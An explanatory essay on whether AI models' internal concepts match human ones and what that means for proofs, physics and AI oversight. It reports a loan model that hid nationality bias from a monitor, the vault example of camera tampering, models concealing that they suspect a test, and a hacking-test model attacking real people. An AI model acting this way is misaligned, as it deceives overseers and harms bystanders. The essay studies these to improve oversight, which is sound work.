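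The Othello models did poorly on this test, although about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal. When trained to output the whole board, a model often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier finding that probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, because a model can contain information about the board and still fail to use it when learning something new.

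An unlabelled feature from an accurate scientific model could therefore be a rule of thumb that suits the training task and is useless for anything else. Familiar concepts can also help a model find a law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

### What a proof checker settles

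Mathematicians can confirm a result with a proof, without new data. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check a proof once every definition and step is written in its notation. It confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds its ideas natural.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had a version of the proof in Lean the next day (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

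A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, a mathematician might want to prove that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included 1, Lean could accept a valid proof of an easier claim. A person can catch this kind of mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

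The checker also cannot show why a theorem is true or which part of the proof might help with another problem. Suppose a proof defines a new kind of object by 40 conditions that no mathematician would have thought of combining. Anyone can copy the definition, test whether something satisfies it and use it in further proofs. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, the proof gives a complete designation of the object, but people may have no interpretation of it. This is the clearest way a concept could be new to people and still certainly correct.

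We would not learn much about the model's units from the proof checker, however. It verifies the text that the model produced, and the model may have reached that text through steps that don't appear in it. A proof written entirely in familiar terms could come from unfamiliar internal features, and the reverse is also possible.

A proof by AI doesn't have to be hard to follow, either. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December, signed by its model Claude. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving points in a space. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays in place. The question was whether every operator of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must similarly keep the points of some smaller space within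 that space. Claude's paper constructs one that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks. Specialists can study a five-page proof line by line, and the computer checks would be equally strong evidence for a proof of 5,000 pages.

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to ask for understanding separately from correctness. STOC, one of their main conferences, still allows authors to use AI but requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

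The videos should expose authors who can't explain their papers at all. But someone could rehearse an AI-written explanation, so a good video is weak evidence of understanding. A better test would make the author deal with new cases, like the test Kim and colleagues propose for machine concepts. A reviewer could ask what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped, or whether the method would work on a related problem.

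### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Newsroom America reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because he believes the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks tools, possibly AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable chunks.

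Other physicists are less worried. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, says in Malone's *AI's black box problem* (2026) that reproducibility matters more than interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel says people could check a fully automated scientist's conclusions by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions.

Particle physicists already work this way to some extent. Machine learning helped them separate signs of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, from more common events, although theory had told them what to look for. Malone reports that without such methods they would have needed 15% to 125% more data to measure the particle as well.

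In 2024 the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported a search without a specific target. An algorithm learned what ordinary collisions look like and flagged the ones that differed. The search found no significant departure from existing theory. If it had, physicists could have looked for the same anomaly in new collisions before anyone had a concept for it.

On her blog Backreaction (2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that machine learning will not end theory. She says physicists will have to learn which algorithm works in which case, as they once learned where each theory applies. This modest kind of understanding doesn't require translating an algorithm's features into human concepts.

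The orbit model shows both the appeal and the danger of judging a model only by its predictions. It could reliably predict where a planet would be next week, and it would pass any number of similar tests. It failed when Vafa and colleagues tested it on forces, which they knew to do because Newton had supplied the concept. Greljo's method can confirm any prediction that people know how to state, but they may not think of the question that would expose a model's limits.

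That doesn't make Krenn's standard right for every purpose. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, says that physicists share the goal of explaining the natural world but differ widely in their methods and in what they accept as evidence. An opaque filter that flags unusual collisions can still be useful, because physicists will examine whatever it flags. An opaque replacement for Newton's law would be much less useful, because people apply that law to problems Newton never considered.

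Krenn's manageable chunks would also have to be large enough that each contains an idea physicists could use on another problem. The steps of a Lean proof are small enough to check one at a time, but a person could check them all without seeing how the argument works.

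## What oversight requires if human concepts are the wrong unit

People who oversee an AI system often have to act before anyone has a idea of their own to explain it, whereas physicists can take leads from an opaque model while they look for one. Oversight means checking what a system does and why, with the power to correct or stop it. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into three stages: auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. At any stage, people may have to notice a problem, explain it, correct it or hold someone responsible, and these four tasks depend on human concepts to different degrees.

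### Four tasks and one biased model

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that other researchers trained to assess invented loan applications. One copy of the model summarized each application, and another made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which avoided the penalty while still signalling to the second copy which applicants to refuse.

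Suppose a bank had used such a model.

| Task | What people need | Must a unit match a human concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A sign that some groups get worse summaries | No. Refusal rates could show it, and so could a unit nobody can name |
| Explaining | A reason that an applicant or regulator can apply to the next case | Not necessarily, but the reason must be in terms they can learn |
| Correcting | A change that removes the bias and leaves good decisions alone | No, but someone must judge whether the new decisions are fair |
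| Holding someone responsible | Who was harmed, what the staff knew and what they could have checked | No. These are mostly questions about people |

Every row still contains a human standard. Nobody could call the summaries biased without some idea of fair treatment.

### Human questions about a machine's mechanism

The best argument for keeping human concepts in oversight is that harm, honesty and consent are human ideas. Whether a patient consented to an operation depends on what she understood and whether she was free to refuse, and no discovery about a model's activations could change that. If a monitor reports only that item 4,117 is active, a doctor can't tell whether to stop until somebody connects the activation to a question people care about.

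The argument shows that the question and the final answer must be in human terms, but not that any single unit must match the concept in the question. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood sugar levels, although no molecule in the blood stands for diabetes.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They compared ordinary linear probes, which can use the whole activation, with probes that could use only a few sparse-autoencoder features.

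The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kinds. To make the task harder, they gave some harmful requests extra text meant to bypass the model's safeguards, and they made some alarming requests innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. A third set of 3,850 requests came from other sources and used kinds of added text that were absent from the training set.

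The linear probe scored 1.0 on the first two sets and 0.999 on the third, where guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training requests. A probe with about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse on the third set. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few interpretable features would capture the real signal without the accidental patterns.

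The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. Linear probes trained on its reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only about 0.001 lower on the training requests, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the third set. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the SAE may have failed to find those concepts. Either way, a probe could detect this human concept from the activations even though no SAE feature matched it.

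Named features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could reveal such faults about as well. In its tests, too, SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones.

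The linear probe needed labels, which people could supply because they could read the requests. They can't supply labels when the model has information they lack.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

1. A predictor receives the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
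2. A search program looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks good although the diamond is gone.
4. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" what happened.

The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the video it predicts and a the actions. Training could produce either of two reporters:

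Direct translator: answer = T(z)

Human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

The direct translator turns the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when the video looks fine. We can also compare their answers when there is an obvious theft.

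| What happens | Video shows | A person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If people label only the cases they are sure about, the training data contain only cases like the first two rows. Both reporters then get every answer right, so training does not favour the translator. If a few cases like the third are included with the wrong label, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

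The example is a serious problem for the human-concept standard. The human simulator's answers match people's in all three rows, so a researcher who scored the reporters by agreement with human labels would choose the one that misses the theft.

A model trained on human writing may well learn both quantities, because to predict what people say, it has to represent what they believe, including their errors. On most data, a unit for "people will think the diamond is there" would look just like a unit for "the diamond is there". Telling them apart requires cases where people are wrong and someone knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault to fool the others and then label what really happened. This would provide some of these cases, but only for tricks a person can devise, not for a plan that relied on physics nobody understands.

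### Why mismatched concepts favour the wrong reporter

Since both reporters give the same answers in training, researchers might try to favour the simpler one. If the predictor tracks where each object is, the translator only has to look up the diamond's location. The simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of interpreting a video, so it would be much longer.

The translator loses this advantage if the predictor tracks, say, atoms instead of objects. The translator then has to define "diamond" and "pedestal" in terms of atoms, while the simulator stays the same length. If the simulator takes 5 million instructions, for example, the translator might take 10,000 for a predictor that tracks objects but 50 million for one that tracks atoms. A preference for short programs would select the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second. Even when Wentworth and Lorell's theorem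 guarantees that a translation exists, training may produce a shorter program instead.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computing time. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to infer what a person would conclude. But the simulator may still be faster if those inferences are fairly easy and the predictor is enormous. Researchers could also look for inconsistent answers, since a simulator might report tampering in one case and report none in a nearly identical case where the signs are hidden. However, a more complex reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent.

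Another approach is to teach people enough to label the difficult cases. AI assistants could help them understand what the predictor has learned, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Training a network to predict how proteins fold, for instance, may take much less computation than training one that can also explain each fold. People could instead adopt whatever concepts predict the video best. If none of those concepts corresponds to a diamond, however, people could not use them to answer the original question.

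These arguments don't show how likely a human simulator is. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want a method that will work however capable AI becomes. They don't think a predictor that reasons about atoms is very likely, and they worry more about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognize the model's distinctions as abstractions at all. The harmful-intent probe shows that a human concept can sometimes be easy to read from a model, but it shows this only for a case that people could label.

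### Trustworthy labels for deception

A detector for deception would be valuable if an AI system ever hid something on purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers can't yet test such a detector properly, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system acts to give someone a false belief. A poker player who bluffs is being strategic, since she would play differently if she thought her opponent could tell, whereas an opossum that plays dead is reacting by instinct.

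The loan model may have planned to hide information from the monitor, or it may have learned a reflex to write harshly about certain nationalities. The summaries would be the same either way, so researchers would have to test it in other situations, for example by telling it that the monitor was off and checking whether it then mentioned nationality openly.

Role-play makes labelling harder. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. After a security incident there, the President asks whether the facility's documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, and also narrated its own actions, writing "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK's rules count this answer as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such instructions were likely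 in real use, and three rated most groups of MASK scenarios as much less plausible than instructions from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Instructions may also change what a model takes to be true. A simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas, but when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to "believe" that it was Qwen, its false answer was not a lie.

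Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stated plan to deceive gives a clear label. But researchers who rely on these statements will label every unspoken deception as honest, so they can't find out whether a detector would catch one. Training a model to lie has a different weakness, because the model may learn only to lie by reflex.

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret objective, and investigators who don't know the objective try to discover it. This avoids part of the problem, because the first group knows what it has hidden. Samuel Marks and other researchers ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly exploited the biases of the programs that scored its answers. The models in the later audits with natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens did the same.

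The investigators' answers can be checked against the hidden objective, a ground truth that most studies of deception lack. But the people who planted the objective could describe it in a sentence, so success shows only that investigators can find objectives that people can describe. Planting can also fail. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point to evidence that training on invented documents sometimes fails to give a model the intended belief, especially if the belief is implausible.

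Even with perfect labels, there might be no single unit to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may often play discovered attacks without having any unit for them, because it finds each one by searching for good moves. Likewise, "deception" could be the right word for what a model does even if nothing in its activations corresponds to it. Current models usually write out a deceptive plan if it is complicated, which gives monitors something to look for, but later models may not need to.

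A deception detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, so none of this shows that such detectors will fail. But a company asked to halt a product because of a detector's warning will want evidence that the detector works on strategic lies.

### Models that suspect a test

A correct label may still describe only how a model behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The rate of false suspicions matters too, because if the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, it could not tell the two apart.

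Monitors can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model doesn't state it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. A monitor that read only what Claude Opus 4.6 said would rarely detect that the model had recognized a test. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

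"Suspecting a test" may also be several things inside a model. Pierucci and colleagues review experiments in which three things varied partly independently: whether a model detected a test, whether it changed its behaviour as a result, and whether it had a representation that researchers could steer. A monitor built for one of these could miss the others.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what a model believed. While AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through the software they worked on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, using invalid arguments, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that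 an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice for noticing problems, because testers can see that the model attacked without settling what it believed. Explaining the attack is harder, because "it thought nobody was real" fits the model's written reasoning but not its answers to direct questions.

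### Whether human psychology is enough

*The persona selection model* of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gives a reason to expect that human psychological terms will usually work for AI assistants. As Pierucci and colleagues summarize it, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it reads. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose beliefs, goals and habits can then be described in roughly human terms. If this is right, overseers can ask whether the Assistant is honest or resentful much as they would ask about a person, and misalignment would be something like a character flaw.

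Marks, Lindsey and Olah contrast this with the "Shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On that view, the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the part of the Assistant, and its own goals could be "alien or inscrutable". Asking the Assistant about its character would then reveal little about that agent.

Pierucci and colleagues raise a concern that applies even to a single agent. Safety tests check for dangers that people have already named, such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. A model's action might instead depend on an internal variable that combines, say, how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how nearly finished the task is. The variable's effects would look like self-preservation in some tests and ordinary diligence in others, and no test for a named danger would reveal the variable behind both.

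Nobody has shown that a current model contains a dangerous variable of this kind, and Pierucci and colleagues say that the incidents involving Claude should not count as evidence of one. Those incidents are also compatible with the persona selection model, since people find poor reasons for what they already want to do. In a separate investigation, Anthropic concluded that one Claude model had reasoned in a biased way towards a conclusion that let it continue its task, a description that could also fit a person.

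To test whether the human vocabulary leaves something out, researchers could describe a model as well as possible in psychological terms and use the description to predict which of its runs will end in harm. They could then add readings from unlabeled units. If the extra readings improved predictions on new runs, the description was incomplete. The researchers would still have to try to name what was missing, because it might be a familiar trait they had overlooked.

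The persona selection model may also fit less well when models learn mainly from one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had learned a human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only their success at a task. Training agents together rewards distinctions that help their partners, whether or not people can follow them. The experiment supports this for the language agents exchange, but extending it to the concepts inside large models is a guess.

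### What the remedies cost and how they fail

If a model's concepts don't match ours, people can change the model, translate it, learn from it, or manage without an interpretation.

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to use human concepts | Labels, and sometimes accuracy | A familiar name hides extra information |
| Have other models translate | Training and running a second model | The translation is fluent but false |
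| Teach people the model's concepts | Experts' time | People learn the wrong distinction, or the model misleads them |
| Monitor designated units without interpreting them | Records of past harm, and staff to check alarms | The unit stops tracking harm when conditions change |
| Judge outcomes alone | Waiting for results and measuring them | The harm is hidden, delayed or irreversible |

Training a model to use human concepts works best when people know which concepts matter. Concept bottleneck models lose little accuracy when classifying birds, but because of concept leakage, the model's "black wings" concept may encode information unrelated to wings. In the vault example, building a "diamond" step into the predictor would not solve the problem either, because people would still label that step by watching the video.

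Translation by another model is useful for finding leads, as when a natural language autoencoder led researchers to mistranslated training examples. The autoencoder is rewarded for reconstructing an activation, not for convincing people, which removes one incentive to produce whatever descriptions people would believe. But false descriptions can reconstruct an activation almost as well as true ones, so overseers need to confirm a translation in some other way before acting on it.

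Teaching people could give them a lasting ability to judge new cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could act as a tutor, tracking what its user knows and offering explanations unprompted. They acknowledge that such conversations may miss important behaviour, and may be the wrong tool if the model is deceptive. As a partial safeguard, they imagine researchers questioning a model while changing its internal parts, and comparing its explanations with the observed effects. Even a perfect tutor would be too slow for monitoring that has to check thousands of actions a minute.

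People can monitor a unit without knowing what it means. Suppose an AI agent makes a million payments for a bank, of which 100 are harmful, and a certain unit is active before 80 of those and before 1,000 of the harmless ones. Staff who review the 1,080 flagged payments will find 80 of the harmful ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably contain none. However, more than nine in ten flagged payments would be harmless, and 20 harmful payments would not be flagged.

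Nobody could predict when such an alarm would stop working. The unit might track something about the current payment software that happens to go with harm, and a software update could then make the alarm useless. Training the agent to avoid setting off the alarm could also break the link between the unit and the harm. Staff would have to keep checking some unflagged payments to find out whether the alarm still worked. People also have to decide which past payments count as harmful, so the records depend on human concepts even if nobody interprets the unit.

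Judging outcomes is usually the simplest remedy, and it might be enough for the loan model, where refusal rates would reveal the bias without access to the model's activations. Judging outcomes suits frequent, reversible decisions with measurable results, but not the vault, where the only visible outcome is the camera picture. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues object that this may fail against sophisticated plans, and that people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

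Correction can combine the last two remedies. Engineers could suppress the unit in the payment system, then count harmful payments and check that ordinary ones still go through. They could do this without a name for the unit, but they would have little idea which side effects to look for.

Responsibility doesn't always require an interpretation either. An employee who ignored an alarm in the payment example would not have known what was wrong. But the bank's records would have shown that a flagged payment was about 740 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and a regulator could reasonably ask why nobody looked at it. An applicant refused by the loan model, however, needs a reason she can dispute, and a unit's number would not give her one.
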